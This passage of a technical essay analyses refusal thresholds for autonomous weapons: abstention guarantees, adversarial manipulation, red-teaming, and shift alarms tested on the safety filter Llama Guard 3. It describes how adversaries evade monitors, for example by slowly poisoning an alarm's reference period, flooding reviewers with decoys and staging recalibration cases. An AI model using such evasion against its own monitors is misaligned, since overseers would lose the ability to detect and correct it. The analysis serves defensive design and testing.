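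These figures understate what a refusal system needs, because the 5% is a share of all field cases. If 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, limiting missed refusals to 5% of unlawful orders requires limiting wrong answers to 0.005% of all orders. A more general version of the bound allows separate limits for wrong answers and abstentions. If the machine may abstain on 5% of ordinary orders, it would need about 20 million labelled orders, even for a single threshold.

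### What Rejectron assumes

The guarantee doesn't contradict the lower limit on the sum of the errors, partly because it assumes that identical inputs always have the same right answer, in training and in the field. An ambulance full of patients and one full of soldiers can look identical on camera but require different answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover perfect mimicry. It also doesn't cover new rules of engagement, unless the machine receives them as an input.

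Even small departures from this assumption matter. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available rule is wrong in a share η of both ordinary and field cases, no method can guarantee that the rates of wrong answers and abstentions will both stay below √(η/8). If η is 1%, that floor is 3.5%. In the worked example, with equal numbers of lawful and unlawful orders and no enemy, η is 15.9% and the floor is 14.1%.

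Rejectron also works on a batch of cases, so it suits a review of the day's orders better than a weapon that has seconds to decide. Its search for rivals can take too long. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that earlier algorithms for PQ learning depend on steps that are impractical even for simple linear rules. The paper gives faster algorithms, but they require the ordinary cases to follow a convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve.

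### Putting a price on abstentions

A program's abstention rate on field cases (Q) is at most its rate on ordinary cases (P) plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the program abstains on 5% of ordinary cases and the distance is 40%, it may abstain on up to 45% of field cases. If the enemy's cases look like nothing in the training data, the distance is 100% and the program may abstain on all of them.

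Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a cost on each abstention. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount, *c*. Their method considers every rule that fits the labelled cases and chooses its abstentions to make the worst possible total cost as low as it can. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per case is at most

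c × (share of cases the enemy altered) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

The first term is the loss a program would have if it knew which cases the enemy had altered and abstained on exactly those. If a referral counts as a tenth of a wrong answer and the enemy alters 20% of cases, the first term is 2%. For a single threshold and 1,000 labelled cases, the second term is about 2.5%, at 90% probability. With the same 1,000 cases, Rejectron's bound is about 15% for each of its two shares.

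The formula assigns the same penalty to the last referral of the day as to the first. If an enemy altered 20% of 100,000 orders, the machine might refer 20,000 orders to headquarters. A headquarters that can review 1,000 a day would have to delay most of them or approve them unread.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, do not penalize a program for abstaining on a case that the enemy planted. Cases arrive one at a time, and the enemy can plant as many as it likes among the ordinary ones. The program learns the right answer after each case. It tries to avoid giving wrong answers and to avoid abstaining on ordinary cases. Over T cases, the AbstainBoost algorithm can keep the number of each error to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. That is about 3% of a million cases, or 1% of 100 million.

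Designers can reduce wrong answers by accepting more needless abstentions, or the reverse, but Yu and Blanchard show that designers cannot make both negligible. For at least one simple set of rules, every program has some enemy that will cause it to average at least 31 wrong answers or at least 500 needless abstentions over a million cases.

AbstainBoost's general guarantee covers an enemy who chooses the planted cases in advance. If the enemy adapts to the program's answers, the proof covers only some sets of rules, including linear ones, and the general question is open. Enemies in war do adapt, as the Russian crews did when they followed stripes with swirls. One version of the algorithm is closer to combat because it learns the right answer only for cases it answered. A military machine would still need to be told promptly whether it was right about every order it carried out or refused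 by itself.

### Why the enemy can choose how the machine fails

These theorems limit wrong answers by allowing abstentions, which the enemy can cause. That tradeoff is reasonable for a filter that sets aside suspicious images for a moderator. In combat, a weapon that abstains either holds fire, which is a false refusal if the target was lawful, or passes the decision to a person, which adds to that person's workload.

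Abstaining also has a drawback when no enemy is present. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, 2021) count an abstention as an error on an unaltered case but not on an altered one. They prove that abstaining over a wider range of inputs reduces a classifier's errors on altered cases but increases its errors on unaltered ones, however designers choose the range.

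The worked example illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the machine refers doubtful orders and must keep its own missed refusals and false refusals each at or below 5%, even if the enemy pushes scores in either direction.

| Push the machine must withstand | Scores it refers | Lawful orders referred when there is no enemy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 to 1.645 | 31.1% |
| 0.5 points | −0.145 to 2.145 | 54.2% |
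| 1 point | −0.645 to 2.645 | 73.6% |
| 2 points | −1.645 to 3.645 | 95.0% |

To withstand a push of any size, the machine would have to refer every order.

### What survives against each aim

If an enemy wants unlawful attacks to go ahead and the machine holds fire whenever it abstains, Rejectron can still guarantee a limit on missed refusals. It doesn't need to assume a limit on the enemy's manipulation, but the inputs must determine the right answer and engineers must have enough labelled cases. Rejectron might have helped the townspeople with the toy turtles in Kwik's story, because a sudden crowd carrying the same odd pattern would stand out in a batch of images, though the sentry guns would have had to wait for that batch before deciding whether to fire.

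The same machine also helps an enemy who wants it to refuse lawful attacks. None of these theorems puts a fixed limit on abstentions in cases the enemy has altered. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the program will abstain on few of the unaltered cases, whatever the enemy does to the others. An enemy would therefore have to disguise each depot it wanted to protect and could not shield them all by staging strange scenes elsewhere. This limit applies to the share of all cases, so the few needless abstentions could still fall on the army's most important targets.

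If a machine instead went ahead with an attack whenever it abstained from judging it, its false refusals could be limited, but an enemy who wanted a massacre would only need to make the scene look unfamiliar.

An enemy who only wants to exhaust the reviewers can produce many odd cases, and the only limit on the resulting abstentions grows in proportion to the number of cases the enemy alters. Against perfect mimicry, only trivial guarantees remain, such as those that come from refusing every order, unless someone has information that the enemy did not fake.

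### When another source of information helps

The lower limit on the two errors depends on everything the machine receives. If engineers add an input that the enemy cannot control, the total variation distance is at least as large as it would be with that input alone. Suppose the enemy controls the camera completely, but a second sensor gives an independent score with the same two curves as in the worked example. A machine that ignored the camera would again have 5% missed refusals and 36.1% false refusals.

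An army seldom knows which sensor the enemy has fooled, so the result depends on how the machine combines its sensors. In the table, the sensors are assumed to be independent, and each has the curves from the worked example. The first three rows use thresholds set for 5% missed refusals, and the last row uses a threshold of 1 for each sensor.

| Rule | Missed, no enemy | False, no enemy | Missed, if the enemy controls one sensor | False, if the enemy controls one sensor |
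|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5.0% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse if either of two is suspicious | 5.0% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Refuse only if both of two are suspicious | 5.0% | 23.2% | 100% | 48.2% |
| Refuse if at least two of three are suspicious | 6.8% | 6.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

With two sensors and these simple rules, an enemy who controls one sensor can still get every lawful attack refused or every unlawful attack carried out, depending on the rule. A third sensor prevents both outcomes.

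More readings from the same sensor help only if the two distributions in the least favourable pair still differ. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the best robust test for several independent readings is the best test for that pair. In the worked example, 11 independent readings would bring both error rates just below 5% if ε were 0.5, but no number of readings would help if ε were 1. Ten photographs of the same painted truck from the same spot also provide little more information than one, because they share nearly all their chance variation.

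The lower limit applies to people too. An officer who sees only the image that deceived the machine cannot do better than the image allows. The officer may still outperform the machine if the machine's score leaves out information that is in the image, as with the striped trucks. Reviewing the same evidence would not have exposed the false medical convoy, but a call to the hospital that supposedly sent it might have.

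If the enemy cannot forge digital signatures, the machine can use them to distinguish its own side's orders from the enemy's fakes, however convincing the wording. But a valid signature doesn't show that an order is lawful, because a commander can also sign an order to commit a massacre.

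## Testing, monitoring and human referral in the field

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about the field and the enemy. An army can test some of these assumptions before it uses a machine by having its own people play the enemy. Once the machine is in use, the army can watch for trouble with alarms that compare new cases with old ones. It can also send doubtful orders to a human, though an enemy may be able to produce them faster than people can read them.

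### What a hostile test can show

A *red team* is a group that an army asks to attack its own system. If the team's attack raises the rate of missed refusals from 5% to 12.6%, the army has firm evidence that the system is vulnerable to that attack. The army learns much less from a failed attack, because a better team might have succeeded.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) includes a theorem showing that the total variation bound for ordinary distribution shift also applies to attacks. An observed rise in the error rate therefore gives a minimum for the distance between the calibration scores and the attacked scores. It gives no maximum, so it cannot certify the machine against a stronger attacker. In the worked example, an enemy who lowers every unlawful score by half a point raises missed refusals by 7.6 percentage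 points. A red team that did this could conclude only that the distance is at least 7.6%, when it is actually 19.7%.

Li tested language models that sort network traffic into five categories. An intruder controls some features of the traffic, such as the number of packets sent. When Li calibrated on traffic with random changes to these features, the prediction sets contained the right category about 95% of the time on new traffic with similar changes, which was the target. Li then simulated an attacker who tried 20 changes to each item and kept the one that worked best against a stand-in program. This rate stayed close to 95%. But when the attacker used the real model's scores to choose among 20 changes, the rate fell to about 87% for one model and to between 76% and 79% for another.

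An army that tested its system against only the first attack would have thought it was safe. Even Li's stronger attacker did not know the threshold. An enemy who captures a weapon may be able to test disguises on it and read its scores, so a red team should have the same access.

Missed refusals also increase with the number of disguises tried. Suppose a random disguise changes a score by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A red team that tries 20 disguises on each target and keeps the best will lower the score by about 0.47 points, which raises missed refusals to about 12%. An enemy who tries 1,000 will lower it by about 0.81 points, which raises missed refusals to about 20%.

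A machine can also pass a hostile test by giving answers too broad to be useful. On the data that Li used for these attacks, the recalibrated sets contained more than four of the five categories on average, even under random changes, so they seldom left out the right one. A test report on a refusal system should therefore state how often the system refuses lawful targets and how often it accepts protected ones. The red team should try to cause both errors, by putting false medical markings on lawful targets and by disguising real medical vehicles as military ones.

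Li shows that no attack, however clever, can move a score that uses only features the attacker cannot change, directly or indirectly. On another set of network data, Li limited the models to five such features, and none of 180 attack attempts changed the models' inputs. The same attack cut the coverage of unrestricted models to below 1%. However, without an attack, the restricted models were right only 86% to 92% of the time, compared with over 99% for the unrestricted ones. Li also found the safe features by trial, so a kind of change that nobody tried might still affect them. It would be hard to find visual features of a truck that an enemy with paint and canvas cannot change.

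### What official rules ask for

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for realistic testing to show that weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It sets no error rate and doesn't specify how many attempts a red team should make or what the team should know, so two suppliers could meet the requirement with tests of very different strength.

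The rule also focuses on unintended engagements rather than the failures a refusal threshold is meant to balance. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version, which listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. That version defined an "unintended engagement" as the use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The definition does not cover false refusals, because a weapon that wrongly holds fire engages nobody. It also doesn't clearly cover a weapon that carries out a deliberate massacre, because the operator did mean to target those people.

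The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be current. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version. On June 5, a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. There appears to be no reliable public account of whether the Pentagon met it.

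CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets for other weapons, as well as drones and missiles. Without this change, a refusal threshold in planning software might not get the tests it would get in a missile. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions but not a complete rewrite. The June memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct what an AI system does, which a hostile test before deployment cannot ensure.

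The directive requires new tests after changes to a system's software or operating state. A new threshold would probably count as such a change, so an army that wants to recalibrate quickly would have to agree in advance on how far engineers may move the threshold without retesting.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. They don't set error rates, but they give a buyer grounds to object if a threshold that engineers tested for desert convoys is used in a city, since that would be outside its defined use.

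### How a shift alarm works

Verdicts on individual orders come late, if at all, so most alarms rely on what the machine can compute without them. Suppose a machine normally refers 5% of orders to a human, and its engineers want to know if that share doubles. They keep a running total that starts at zero. Each referral adds 0.693, the natural logarithm of 10/5, and every other order subtracts 0.054, the natural logarithm of 95/90. They don't let the total fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 5.

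At the normal referral rate, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) stays low because its subtractions outweigh its additions. It tends to climb once the machine refers more than about 7.2% of orders.

| Share of orders referred | Average number of orders before the alarm, about |
|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 11,000 |
| 7% | 900 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 30% | 30 |

At 200 orders an hour, the alarm would detect a jump to 30% in about nine minutes and would go off falsely about once every two days. Raising the limit from 5 to 7 would reduce false alarms to about one per 80,000 orders, but the alarm would need about 300 orders instead of 200 to detect a doubling.

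*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested an alarm of this type on the safety filter Llama Guard 3. A small separate program reads the filter's internal signals and estimates how likely each decision is to be right. The alarm counts decisions rated probably wrong or not clearly right, and sounds if they become more common than in a reference period of 2,000 ordinary items.

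The researchers then mixed in a type of harmful material that the additional program had not seen in training, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did this ten times with each of ten types, and the alarm sounded in all 100 runs. In the median run, the share had reached 11.5% when the alarm sounded. The filter had by then processed about 7,300 items since the attack began, including about 420 attack items. Depending on the type, the filter wrongly let through between a tenth and two-fifths of the attack items.

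On ordinary traffic, the alarm sounded in 14 of 90 runs (15.6%), within the 30% the researchers had allowed. A standard statistical comparison of old and new scores gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs. It also detected every attack, but by then the median share had reached 13.4%, which meant about 150 more attack items. Another published method gave false alarms in all 90 runs. An army would have to test each alarm on its own traffic, since a method that works well elsewhere may be useless there.

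Nobody in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment was trying to avoid detection, although they call the added material an attack. The 90 ordinary runs also came from one collection of text, so they are weak evidence of how often the alarm would sound in a war.

### How an enemy can avoid or provoke an alarm

Unlawful orders are so rare that an enemy can alter the scores of all of them with little effect on the total number of refusals. In the worked example, lowering the scores of all 100 unlawful orders in 100,000 by two points would make the machine carry out 64 of them instead of 5. Total refusals would fall by 59, from about 36,200. That total typically varies by about 150 by chance, so an alarm on the refusal rate would almost certainly miss the change.

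A patient enemy can also exploit updates to the reference period. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks on the same system, using one type of attack after another in each. After each repair, they added the attack material to the reference, so the alarm treated it as normal. In the longest series, this material eventually made up more than half of the reference. Two series ended with an attack that never raised the alarm, although both types had always raised it when compared with clean traffic. Without an alarm there was no review, so nobody could tell whether those last attacks had done harm.

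Engineers could keep the original reference instead. Slow changes would then add up and eventually set off the alarm, but winter, new uniforms and a move to another front would set it off too.

An enemy may also trigger alarms on purpose. A few cheap decoys every night could cause so many alarms that soldiers stop paying attention, and the enemy could then begin the real deception. The decoys would also let the enemy see how the army responds. Li found that a high rate of cases needing human review can mean an attack or an overly cautious threshold, depending on the model and the data. An army therefore has to measure the rate on ordinary traffic before it treats a high rate as evidence of an attack.

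### What to do when the alarm sounds

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible responses when a language model produces suspicious text: stop the model, run a stronger check or ask a human. An army could use the same responses, and could also change the threshold.

A machine that refuses every order after an alarm won't carry out an order it should have refused, but anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop it from operating. This might be acceptable for a drone looking for trucks, but an air defence system that stopped firing would let incoming missiles through.

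Switching to a stricter threshold is a milder response. In the worked example, lowering the threshold to −0.145 protects against an enemy who lowers scores by half a point. But a shift alarm may not reveal what the enemy wants. If the enemy has been adding a point to the scores of lawful attacks, the machine is already refusing 74.1% of them. The stricter threshold would raise that to 87.4%, which would help the enemy.

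A stronger check helps only if it uses better evidence or a better score. Schirmer and colleagues tested alarms that stop a language model partway through an answer. The alarms caught nearly all harmful answers in one collection when they used a filter trained for that task, but fewer than 80% in another collection when they used a general-purpose filter. For a weapon, a second sensor may be a better check than a larger program that processes the same faked image.

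Recalibration on new cases is the only one of these responses that can adapt the threshold to the new conditions, but it is slow. Sandoval and Topcu repaired their additional program by retraining it on newly labelled items. Within a limit of 1,500 labels, 79 of 100 repairs met their standard, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600. At 20 cases an hour, a lawyer would need 30 hours to label that many. The standard required only that performance not be too far below its level before the attack. In 35 of those 79 repairs, the repaired program caught no more harmful material than the unrepaired one.

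The enemy may also stage some of the new cases. Suppose engineers recalibrate on 199 unlawful cases from the field, but the enemy staged 100 of them to be so blatant that any machine would refuse. The rule still allows nine misses, and all nine now come from the 99 genuine cases. The missed refusal rate for genuine cases is then 10%, twice the target. A final check on other new cases would not reveal the problem if the enemy had staged the same share of those.

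Engineers could keep the old calibration set, compute one threshold from it and another from the new set, and use the lower of the two. Staged scenes could then lower the threshold but not raise it.

### When referrals outrun the reviewers

Referring cases to a human avoids some of these problems as long as the human has time to review them. Suppose one officer can review 20 cases an hour, and the machine receives 200 orders an hour and refers 5% of them. The officer gets 10 cases an hour and is busy half the time. If decoys raise the referral rate to 30%, the officer gets 60 cases an hour and 40 of them go unreviewed. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 320 cases, or 16 hours of work.

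The alarm described above would detect the jump within minutes, but keeping up with the cases would still take two more officers. If the officer picks cases at random, two-thirds of the genuinely doubtful ones go unreviewed along with the decoys. The army must also decide what the machine does with unreviewed orders. If it carries them out, it will carry out some that it should have refused. If it holds them, lawful attacks may come too late, which has the same effect as refusing them when the enemy is about to move.

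The officer could also try to read all 60 cases, at one minute each instead of three. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in an April 2026 policy paper that short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That rule would prevent instant approval, but it would still let the officer clear all 60 cases in five minutes, at five seconds each instead of the three minutes each review needs.

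The paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it cannot show how quickly reviewers' mistakes increase with their workload. Public evidence on how officers handle a machine's referrals under pressure appears scarce.

Officers are probably more likely to approve orders carelessly when unlawful ones are rare. In the earlier example with two thresholds, about 1 in 1,000 referred orders was unlawful. An officer who reviewed 20 an hour would see an unlawful order about once every 50 hours, and could approve everything and be right 99.9% of the time. An army could add known unlawful test cases to the queue to measure how many the officer catches, much as airports show screeners X-ray images of fake weapons. One test case an hour would take 5% of the officer's time.

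Reviewers may also misunderstand the machine's reported error rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even researchers sometimes describe a conformal guarantee as if it applied to each individual case, though it holds only on average. An officer who hears that the machine has a 5% error rate might similarly think that the order on the screen has a 5% chance of being unlawful. In the two-threshold example, the average chance for a referred order is 0.1%.

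A prediction set such as "tank, truck or ambulance" doesn't indicate which label is most likely, so each officer has to invent a rule for using it. One might hold fire whenever the set includes an ambulance, while another might go by the first item. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that prediction sets suit people who want to make the worst outcome as mild as possible. Calibrated probabilities would let officers weigh the risk of wrongly firing against the risk of wrongly holding fire, but probabilities are often wrong after a distribution shift, which is when the machine is likely to refer the most cases.

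Telling officers that the machine is unsure can still help if it prompts them to look for more evidence, but calling a hospital about a suspicious convoy could easily take longer than three minutes.

### What a statement of the guarantee should contain

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants suppliers to document their training data, known failures and suitable uses before they can win a contract. For a refusal threshold, this documentation should also state exactly what the supplier guarantees and when the guarantee ends. The table gives illustrative entries for the worked example.

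| Part of the statement | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Error controlled | The machine carries out at most 5% of unlawful orders, on average over possible calibration sets. There is no guarantee for false refusals, which were 36.1% in testing. |
| Cases used | 199 unlawful orders from exercises in open country, which three military lawyers labelled. |
| Manipulation budget | Zero. The 5% does not apply if an enemy alters the inputs. |
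| Feedback | Lawyers review a random tenth of all orders within 30 days. The threshold does not change between reviews. |
| Expiry | The guarantee ends if the shift alarm sounds, the rules of engagement change, engineers update the software or the unit moves into a town. |

A supplier might worry that a budget of zero makes the product look weak. The supplier could add that a red team with access to the scores tried 20 disguises per target and raised missed refusals to about 12%. That would be useful to a buyer, but the supplier should list it as a test result rather than a guarantee, which the buyer might take to mean that no enemy could do worse.

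The buyer can use the entry on feedback to judge how soon anyone could discover that the 5% is wrong. If lawyers reviewed a random tenth of orders, they would find about 10 unlawful orders in every 100,000, so it could take months to tell a 5% rate of missed refusals from a 15% rate. A supplier that promises an adaptive threshold should also state who will provide the verdicts used to adjust it, and how quickly.

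The guarantee's expiry should depend on events as well as dates, since a unit can move from desert to city in a day. Li recommends that operators recalibrate in response to observed drift instead of on a fixed schedule. The statement should also specify what the machine does after the guarantee expires, because the unit may be under fire at the time.
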